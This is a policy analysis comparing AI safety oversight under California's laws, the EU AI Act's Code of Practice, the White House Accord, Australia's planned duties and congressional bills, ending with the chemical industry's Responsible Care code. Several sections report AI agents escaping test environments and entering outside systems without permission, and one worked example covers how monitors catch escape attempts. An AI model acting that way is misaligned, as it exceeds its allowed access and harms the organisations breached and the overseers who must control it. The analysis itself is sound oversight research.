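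The office of the senator who wrote SB 813 describes it as a voluntary framework. No developer has to hire a verifier, and failing to meet a standard identified under the law does not by itself make a company liable. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a completed audit is relevant but not conclusive. This is more cautious than the Texas defence, because a company with a favourable audit can still lose. The designation criteria apply to the auditors and don't set the level of safety a model must reach to pass.

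New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to SB 53. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027, and Illinois will add audits from 2028. The audits could fill part of the gap in California's law, depending on what the auditors have to judge. If they only check whether a company followed its own framework, they would catch violations but could do little about a weak framework. To judge whether the safeguards were adequate, they would also need either a stated standard or permission to set one.

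### The November 2026 recommendations

In September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents, Newsom issued an executive order asking for ways to strengthen the state's safety laws. One option, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, was to have companies' frameworks verified against standards that an independent verification organisation deemed adequate. The verifiers would then have set the minimum standard. A company that wanted an easy audit could have compared verifiers' standards and hired the least demanding verifier, even if no fee depended on the result.

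Under the recommendations that Newsom released on 18 November, the state, "not companies themselves", would set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the announcement published by Random Lengths News. Independent organisations would test and verify companies' work during training, development and deployment. The state could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and could limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

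Some of the details respond to problems with SB 53 and SB 813. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would license verifiers and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or expertise. The state should also consider assigning evaluations to verifiers, so that companies no longer choose their own auditors. Rif Saurous of the evaluation group METR had told a state senate hearing that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies would keep working with them. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and to report more kinds of incident. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

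These proposals would address both objections to guidance without a minimum, since the state would define what was enough and someone independent would check. But someone still has to write the baseline standards, which is the most difficult part. Those standards would refer to national and international ones, and NIST's framework shows that a recognised standard can let the company set the level. A baseline that only required every company to have capability thresholds would add little to SB 53. A baseline would set a minimum that an outsider could check if it required a developer to show, for example, that expert testers could not get past its safeguards within a given number of hours.

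Most of these changes need legislation. The governor can tell agencies to work faster on SB 813 and AB 1405, as the September order did. But SB 53 itself sets the 15-day deadline, defines an incident and lists the protected employees, so changing any of these means amending it. SB 813 expressly lets developers choose not to hire a verifier, so compulsory audits would need a new statute, as would binding baseline standards and a shutdown power. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December 2026, and any that pass will probably go to Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra.

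## The European Union: legal duties and a voluntary code

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on the developers of the most advanced models. EU officials can therefore reject a developer's framework as inadequate, which no California official can do under SB 53. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet the AI Act's duties, just as advisory circulars describe ways to comply with aircraft rules.

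The duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, says this category currently covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to the summary in INNOQ's *Article 55*, the company must evaluate its model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure an "adequate level" of cybersecurity. The article gives no numbers for these duties, and CSET finds it unclear what "assess and mitigate" means in practice.

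*Article 55*, reproduced in full by Mishcon de Reya, lets a company rely on an approved code until a harmonised standard is published. Harmonised standards are detailed technical standards that European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. A company that meets one is legally presumed to comply. A company that uses neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

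Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods. The Act reserves the "presumption of conformity" for harmonised standards, although CSET credits the Code with it. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. It therefore protects a company less than one of Britain's Approved Codes of Practice does.

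### The Safety and Security chapter

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has three chapters. The one on systemic risk sets out a cycle of steps that a company completes before releasing a model and repeats if the risk changes materially. Some steps set a level that an outsider could check, while others largely let the company decide the level.

| Step | What the Code fixes | What the company decides |
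|---|---|---|
| Framework | Finished two weeks before release, reviewed at least yearly | Its processes and measures |
| Identifying risks | Four risks that every company must consider | Which other risks to add |
| Analysing risks | Methods that are at least state of the art | Which tests to run, and whether to estimate risk in numbers or words |
| Accepting risk | Measurable tiers for the four risks; no release if the risk is unacceptable | Where the tiers lie and how much risk is acceptable |
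| Safeguards | Must withstand attempts to defeat them | Which safeguards to use and how strong they are |
| Security | A minimum class of attacker and a list of measures | Substitutes that achieve the same objectives |
| Model report | Goes to the Commission's AI Office, normally by release | The argument that the risk is acceptable |
| External evaluation | Required, with two exceptions | Who the evaluators are |
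| Incident reports | First report within 2 to 15 days | The level of detail, according to severity |

The framework is the same kind of document that frontier developers already publish, but the company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of its approval. The framework must include a forecast of when the company's models will reach the next risk tier.

The four compulsory risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. This list sets a real minimum on scope, because CSET cites a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks.

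When a company tests for these risks, it must draw out at least as much of the model's ability as a relevant malicious user could. The Code suggests testers need at least 20 business days for most risks, which might prevent some of the kind of rushed testing that Anthropic complained about when it worked under its own early deadlines. The company must then estimate how likely and severe the harm is, but it can give this estimate as a single word, such as "moderate".

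#### Acceptable risk

Each company decides how much risk is acceptable. The developer in the earlier example tests whether novices can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure and sets its threshold at 20 percent success. If a competitor sets its threshold at 60 percent, and 35 percent of novices succeed with either company's model, the first company has to add safeguards or hold back its model, while the second can go ahead. The second company's threshold is measurable, describes a capability and lies above what its model can do, as the Code requires. The company would still have to justify the figure to the AI Office and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests, but the Code doesn't specify how large the margin must be.

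The word "measurable" excludes some of the vaguest promises. A threshold of "meaningful uplift" with no test attached would probably fail. A company can update its framework at any time, so CSET seems to go too far in also arguing that setting the tiers in advance prevents a company from adjusting its tolerance just before a release. But the company must explain the change in a log that the AI Office receives, so the office would at least know that a threshold had moved from 20 percent to 60 percent.

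#### Safeguards and security

Under the Code, safeguards against misuse must be "appropriate", a word its glossary defines more fully than most company frameworks do. An appropriate measure is suitable and necessary for its purpose, and may draw on best practice, the state of the art or something newer. Best practice means the methods that developers of such models accept as the best available. The state of the art is the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice.

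The required level therefore rises as the field improves. If one developer's classifiers stop 99 in 100 attempts at misuse, the AI Office can ask why another developer's stop only 60. But if every developer's classifiers are poor, the office would have to point to research that no company has put into practice, much as the court in *The T.J. Hooper* faulted a tug owner for not providing radios, which few tugs carried.

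The Code comes closer to setting a fixed level for security. A company must aim to keep out at least those attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. It must also plan for insiders, some of whom Anthropic had excluded from its own security standard two months before the Code appeared. The Code lists specific measures, such as multi-factor authentication and sandboxes that keep a model from copying itself out, but a company may substitute others that achieve the same objective. The security rules don't apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

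#### Reports and outside evaluators

The model report must explain why the company considers the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can examine the evidence behind the scores. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the model goes on sale, whereas the FAA must approve a new aircraft design. The AI Office may let a company acting in good faith send the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim version.

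Outside evaluators with no financial dependence on the company must also test the model, unless the model is no riskier than one already accepted as safe or the company looked early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of such a search. The second exception could matter a good deal, because *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool of qualified evaluators as very thin. A company that uses this exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

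If a model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the company has two days to report it. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The five-day rule would probably apply if an AI agent hacked another company, an incident the developer might not have to report in California.

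Most of this information stays with the AI Office. Companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, which CSET regards as a serious limit on public scrutiny. Developers also covered by California's law must publish their frameworks anyway.

### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any of it. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the leading Chinese developers, are not on the list either.

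Companies may legally refuse to sign the Code, but all of the Act's duties still apply to them. Refusing mainly affects how much they have to explain. Christoph reports that under the Commission's guidelines, signatories receive more trust, while other companies can expect more requests for information and must answer in greater detail. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters another way. If so, the Code is a benchmark even for companies that refused to sign, such as Meta. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

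The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned safety, security and external evaluation. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission did not name the recipients, so outsiders cannot tell whether Meta has had to answer more questions than the code's signatories. Signing has not protected companies from scrutiny, since OpenAI and Anthropic, the two that now face the most serious inquiries, both signed.

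### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model (including its source code), and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with sales of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, whereas the maximum in California is $1 million per violation. A fine that large could exceed what the company gains by releasing a model too early.

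The first test concerns the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing their replies.

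The companies may be able to argue that the Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research and some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told reporters the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model gets out and affects the EU market. The Code is clearer than the Act on this point, because signatories agree to manage risk throughout a model's life, including development before release. But a promise in a voluntary code may not extend the Commission's legal powers.

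The AI Office also has few people for the job. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. Christoph cites a recommendation for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office can call on a scientific panel of 60 outside experts, who can formally alert it to systemic risks. Three of them, Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, helped lead the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter, so the office can ask them what the chapter's vaguer phrases were meant to require. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what companies tell it.

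Political pressure could make the Commission more cautious. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) reports that researchers and civil-society groups had urged the Commission to use its new powers early, since the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years.

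### The missing technical standards

Another part of the Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use in hiring or officials use at borders. Their providers were supposed to check them against harmonised standards, but the standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that companies have been filling the gap with their own definitions of compliance. Companies still have to document their compliance, and without a published standard, those documents define in practice what the law requires. A court later deciding whether a system was accurate enough will probably start from what the company wrote.

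The article illustrates the danger with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a tax agency used an algorithm to detect fraud and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. No published standard set an acceptable error rate or specified how carefully an official had to review each case, so nothing forced a correction before the harm spread. The example is useful but not conclusive, because a standard would have helped only if someone had measured the errors and acted on them.

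The EU responded to the delay in detailed standards by postponing the duties for high-risk systems. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved most high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. For the most advanced models, the EU used the Code in place of a standard and put an official in charge of judging the result. This approach is close to what Schuett and colleagues recommended for a field too immature for specific rules.

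### Whether companies still define compliance for themselves

*The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* proposes testing any AI rule by whether a regulator can use it to judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. The article doesn't apply this test to the Code, but the Code passes in part. A regulator can tell from the text whether a company ignored the risk of cyberattacks, skipped outside evaluation without an excuse or reported a breach three weeks late, but to judge whether a risk is acceptable, the regulator starts with a figure that the company proposed.

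CSET calls the chapter the "clearest articulation to date" of what the EU expects and considers it a minimum standard well above current industry practice. CSET concedes that companies choose their own level of acceptable risk. Its case is strongest on process, because the Code requires many measures that company frameworks seldom promised, such as outside evaluation and a written argument for each release. It is not yet known whether these requirements make models safer.

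The AI Office doesn't have to accept the company's figure. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the office could decide that a company with a 60 percent threshold had breached its legal duty to mitigate the risk, and order it to do more. It would then have to defend that decision, possibly in court, without a number in the Act or the Code to support it. The Commission can also accept a company's offer to reduce a risk and make the offer legally binding, which Christoph compares to settlements in EU competition cases. Either route would set a level for one company that might, over time, become the minimum for others.

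Under the Code, the AI Office judges a company's safety practice, but the company largely proposes what level of risk is acceptable. A developer in the EU can no longer decide for itself that its practice is adequate, provided the AI Office has the staff and the will to disagree. Confidentiality may slow the development of a common minimum standard, because a company that weakens its framework cannot learn from rejections the office never publishes. Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could set a more public precedent. Bloomberg's sources said the escapes might count as a failure of risk assessment, and the Commission would have to explain what an adequate assessment would have included to establish such a failure.

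## The White House Accord and Australia's planned AI Standards

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had entered other organisations' computers without permission. OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government health website in June and the AI company Hugging Face in July. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed outside systems, and Meta reported a model that reached beyond its test environment. An Anthropic test model also submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Most of these incidents happened during testing, when outsiders see little of what a company does.

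The American government responded on 29 September by announcing voluntary commitments from six companies, while the Australian government announced on 10 November that it would legislate.

### The Accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI of every kind.) Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed the EU's code, are not among the six. The text fits on one page and commits each company to four layers of "controls and audits":

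1. internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, during both training and deployment, and that stop it from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work as intended and makes sure that problems are fixed
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended
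4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that problems are fixed

Suppose an agent finds a way out of its test environment. The first layer should raise an alarm and stop the agent. If the alarm doesn't cover some kinds of test, the second layer should detect the gap. The third should find it if the internal team missed it or played it down. If managers know about the gap but leave it open because fixing it would delay a release, the directors should hear about it from someone other than those managers.

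No law requires the steps in the Accord. The National Law Review explains that the Accord carries no penalties and that no federal agency supervises compliance or certifies the results. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The text allows for later legislation, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

The Accord improves on the voluntary commitments that companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 by including an outside auditor. Nobody had designed a way to monitor whether companies kept the earlier commitments. The Accord's internal team also addresses a known weakness, since most of the company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored got zero for internal audit.

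### The December deadlines

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, chaired by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton. The White House then published the deadlines below, as reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The third column lists what each commitment leaves open.

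| Deadline | Commitment | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team | Its size and authority |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor tests and when it finishes |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | Which controls, and how soon |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | The level |
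| 31 January 2027 | Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Whether it happens, since companies only "aim" to do this |

The order is a little odd. Each company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to have the standards that the auditor would presumably use. The auditor might help to write them, but it would then be judging its own work. Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO* that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped to design the controls under review. (Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules for auditors, though the point is a standard one in her profession.)

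A company could also announce on 31 December that it has an auditor, before the auditor has examined anything. The argument against guidance without a minimum applies to the credit the company could gain this way, because the announcement would be the same whatever the auditor later found.

### What a self-written minimum can do

The White House's phrase, as Reuters quoted it in The Standard, is "minimum internal standards for internal controls". The word "internal" suggests that each of the six companies will write its own standards, though the phrase could also be read as promising a common minimum. The White House published no minimum level that all six would have to meet.

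A minimum standard that a company writes for itself still has some use, because it can bind the company's staff. If the rule is that no agent test may run without monitoring, a team that is late with a release can't quietly switch the monitoring off. The rule does not bind the company's leaders in the same way, since they can change it. Anthropic and xAI have both rewritten parts of their frameworks without needing outside approval.

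A hypothetical example shows what the auditor could and couldn't establish. Two companies each run 10,000 agent tests a month, and the agent tries to escape in one of every 1,000 tests, or ten times a month at each company.

The first company's minimum standard requires an automatic monitor to watch every test and stop at least 95 percent of escape attempts. The second company's standard requires staff to read the logs of a random 5 percent of tests within a week. The auditor stages 100 escape attempts at the first company, and the monitor stops 96. At the second, the auditor confirms that staff read 500 logs last month, all within the week.

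Both sets of controls are working as intended, which is all the auditor has to assess under the Accord. But at the first company, one real attempt gets past the monitor about every two months. At the second, nothing stops the ten attempts each month. Staff there read, on average, about one of the relevant logs every two months, up to a week after the event.

The audit in this example would still catch a third company that copied the first company's standard but whose monitor missed half the staged attempts. Such an audit can bring a company's practice up to the level of its promises, but it can't raise the promises themselves. It also gives the company a reason to keep them modest, because a low standard is easier to pass. California's law creates a similar incentive by making a company liable for breaking its own framework.

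An auditor who wanted to go further could look for a criterion in a few places. The first is the Accord itself, under which the controls should ensure that models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways. Read strictly, that allows no intrusions, so the second company fails as soon as one of its agents gets into someone else's computer. But the auditor would have to know about the intrusion, and a company that reads 5 percent of its logs may not know about it either.

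Auditors could also use a standard from elsewhere. Desai describes a new scheme that combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's internal controls, with a certification for AI agents that includes quarterly technical tests. If all six companies chose the same scheme, outsiders could compare the results. The Accord does not require them to, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement specifies neither a common auditor nor a single testing method.

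The most promising source of minimum standards may be the companies' agreement to meet regularly and set standards and best practices. If the six companies pooled what they have learned from their own incidents, they could probably write a better standard for agent testing than most governments could today. But if all six have to agree, the least careful company can veto any standard. The meetings could also create antitrust risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development.

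AI developers recently told a British House of Commons committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that they set their own, differing safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee concluded that ministers should decide which risks are acceptable, with technical advice from the UK's AI Security Institute, and that a separate regulator should enforce the limits. California's November recommendations would also have the state, rather than companies, set the baseline.

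### The arguments over the Accord

Supporters can point first to the Accord's speed. If the companies keep to the dates, all six will have outside auditors about three months after signing. Legislation imposing the same duty would take much longer, as Australia's timetable shows. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the Accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology (statement reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the move towards self-regulation "in many ways a positive step" but finds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

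A second argument is that the companies understand their systems better than any regulator does, and that detailed technical rules could soon be obsolete. The National Law Review suggests that a requirement to have effective controls and independent tests "may age considerably better" than a rule about how to build a model. That supports letting companies choose their methods, but not making the whole arrangement voluntary. The National Law Review also says the Accord may matter more as a model for legislation than as a set of promises.

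The third argument is that the design is familiar. Banks, manufacturers and listed companies already use the same sequence of management controls, internal checks, outside checks and board oversight. A listed company's auditor, however, checks its accounts against rules the company did not write, the law requires the audit, and investors can read the auditor's opinion. The Accord has the same sequence but no common rules, no legal requirement for the checks and no publication of the results. The United States also tried voluntary oversight of its large investment banks in the years before the 2008 crisis.

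Critics mostly focus on the auditors. The Accord doesn't specify who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai argues that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of "vastly different levels of rigor and objectivity". An evaluator might agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report, which customers could mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. The company chooses and pays the auditor, and nobody has to publish the findings. The Accord also doesn't specify what directors on the board committee must do when an auditor reports something serious.

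A company that broke its promises might still face some legal risk. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards, and a company that announced a minimum standard and ignored it could face a similar claim. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive business practices, sits on the task force. A company can reduce this kind of liability by saying less in public, because the liability depends on its public statements.

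### Australia's change of course

Australia spent several years on voluntary guidance before it decided to legislate. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) lists ethics principles in 2019, a Voluntary AI Safety Standard in 2024 and Guidance for AI Adoption in 2025. The 2024 standard contained ten "guardrails", such as testing systems and keeping records. The government also proposed ten compulsory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI that year. The first nine were nearly identical to the voluntary ones, but the tenth replaced stakeholder engagement with a conformity assessment, a formal demonstration that the developer had complied with the other nine.

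The government did not go ahead with the compulsory version. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 favoured voluntary guidance and targeted changes to existing laws. The government changed its position on 15 July 2026, when the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised national AI standards backed by legislation.

Albanese announced this reversal in July, two months before the government learned of OpenAI's June breach of the health website, so the breach does not explain it. The standards he described in that speech were mainly about other issues, including the energy and water that data centres use, payment for artists, and the responsible use of AI. In November he explained the July decision by saying that AI companies would lack community support without a "social licence". The breach probably did change the content of the plan, which now includes specific safety duties for frontier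 developers.

The agent had entered systems including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Albanese said the direct effects were minor but that a similar incident elsewhere might be more serious. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the federal police did not open a criminal investigation because they had received no formal report of a crime. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the company's apology before a parliamentary inquiry. He said staff could now stop training if a model used the internet in a way it wasn't supposed to, and that OpenAI would support mandatory incident reporting, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

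On 10 November the government announced that any frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia will have six legal obligations. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists them:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from its models
- allow independent evaluation of its models
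- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce these duties, with "significant penalties" for companies that breach them. Australia's AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise and, according to Information Age, carry out the independent assessments. This would prevent developers from choosing a lenient evaluator, which the Accord allows.

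None of the six obligations has a set level yet. "Maintain security controls" would cover both companies in the example above. The reporting duty, which is the clearest response to what happened in June, will have a level once parliament chooses a number of hours or days. The last obligation could eventually matter most because it would let the government add levels without passing a new law each time, as long as the legislation gives someone the power to write them.

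The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the breach. One is to consider a new criminal offence for a company whose model causes harm after the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. As in negligence law, courts would decide afterwards what was reasonable, but a prosecution wouldn't depend on victims being able to recover their losses.

### What Australia has not decided

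The announcement came without draft legislation. Piper Alderman lists several open questions, and most of them concern the points that would decide how strict the regime is:

- whether computing power, capability, revenue or something else will define a frontier AI company
- what counts as a serious risk or a notifiable incident, and how fast "rapidly" is
- how much access evaluators will get to a company's models and confidential information
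- how large the penalties will be, and whether directors could be personally liable
- when the duties will start

The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would do the testing. Its chief executive, Prins Ralson, wanted the government to set capability requirements for evaluators and asked how anyone would know they could do the job. Desai makes much the same complaint about the Accord. A legal duty to allow evaluation doesn't produce competent evaluators, and the EU is already short of them.

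A joint parliamentary committee added some details in its final report in late November. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee wants evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities. An evaluator with that access could have seen, without waiting for the company to report it, that an agent had left its test environment. But the leading developers do most of their training and testing abroad, so the committee suggests that companies training offshore could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. Australia would then depend on those institutes' access, and Britain's institute, one of the most experienced, still relies on voluntary cooperation.

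The committee also recommended that regulators should not be able to impose penalties based on information that companies must report about possible unauthorised activity. This protection would remove a reason for companies to define incidents narrowly and report as little as possible, but it might also let a careless company escape a penalty by reporting promptly. As a compromise, the committee would still let a regulator investigate independently and penalise what it found. The government has accepted a recommendation to explore such protections but did not mention them in its plan.

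Ministers expect to announce more details by the end of 2026 and to bring a bill to parliament in 2027. Parliament has already passed a separate law, the Digital Duty of Care, which requires online services, including AI chatbots, to identify foreseeable risks of harm and act to reduce them. Like the American workplace safety duty, this duty is binding but broad. ASPI's *Australia passes its Digital Duty of Care law* (2026) reports that companies can be fined up to 5 percent of worldwide turnover and that Australians will be able to sue platforms that breach the duty. The law takes effect in late 2027.

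### Bills in Congress

Congress is considering whether to replace voluntary commitments with law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, and Anthropic has circulated a fourth. None of the four has become law.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Distinguishing feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
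| MONITOR Act | Put forward by Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Places government evaluators inside AI companies |
| Anthropic's draft | Shared privately with members of Congress | Only a federal judge could halt a model |

The first three would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. The FRONTIER Act is the closest to the Accord because, according to Crowell & Moring, it would turn internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation into law. Even without binding standards, its regulator would have to decide which models were too dangerous, and companies could learn roughly what the minimum was from those decisions.

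Under the MONITOR Act, officials would make such a decision about every advanced model, so a minimum standard would probably emerge sooner. The SAFE AI Act would go furthest in other ways, by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, including intrusions like those of 2026, and by letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that would cover only companies with very large models and either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each developer regularly and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. The department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, but only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously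 injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

This draft gives figures for how large the harm must be but not for how likely, the same gap that Stelling and colleagues found in company frameworks. A judge would have to decide whether a one percent chance of 50 deaths was enough. According to Baker Botts, the threshold is also higher than the damage caused by any incident the leading companies have disclosed, so the department would have to persuade the judge that an escape with minor consequences showed a risk of much greater harm. Unlike the other three proposals, Anthropic's would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If states strengthen their laws first, as California's governor has proposed, the federal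 minimum could lower the standard there.

Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again in the next one. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if the next Congress passed it in its first month, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.

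## Chemical plants and pipelines: how voluntary codes performed

Most voluntary AI commitments are too recent for researchers to have measured their effect on harm, but some older industries have longer records. American chemical companies have had a voluntary code since 1989, and researchers have compared how much members and non-members pollute. American pipeline operators had only voluntary security guidelines until 2021, when a cyberattack prompted the government to issue binding orders.

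### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls found that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, so the disaster hurt the whole industry. The share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In October 1989 the main American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted the Responsible Care code and made it a condition of membership. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had versions of the code, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

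The American version contained more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as emergency planning, worker safety and pollution. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, explain that these practices prescribed actions but not results. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. A company could comply by redesigning its production process or by starting a programme to use less paper in its offices.

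Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. No outsider had to check it. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the code, but it had never expelled anyone. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can punish one another.

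Responsible Care therefore fits the first two premises of the argument against guidance without a minimum, because it stated no sufficient level of care and nobody with authority assessed the companies. It could still have worked, since executives of careless companies might have felt embarrassed at industry meetings, and companies could have taught each other cheap ways to cut waste. But a company could also have joined, done very little, and pointed to its membership when sued or criticised.

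### Who belonged

King and Lenox (2000) studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Their data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants above a certain size must report their emissions. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, and treated a plant as dirty for its type if it emitted more than predicted.

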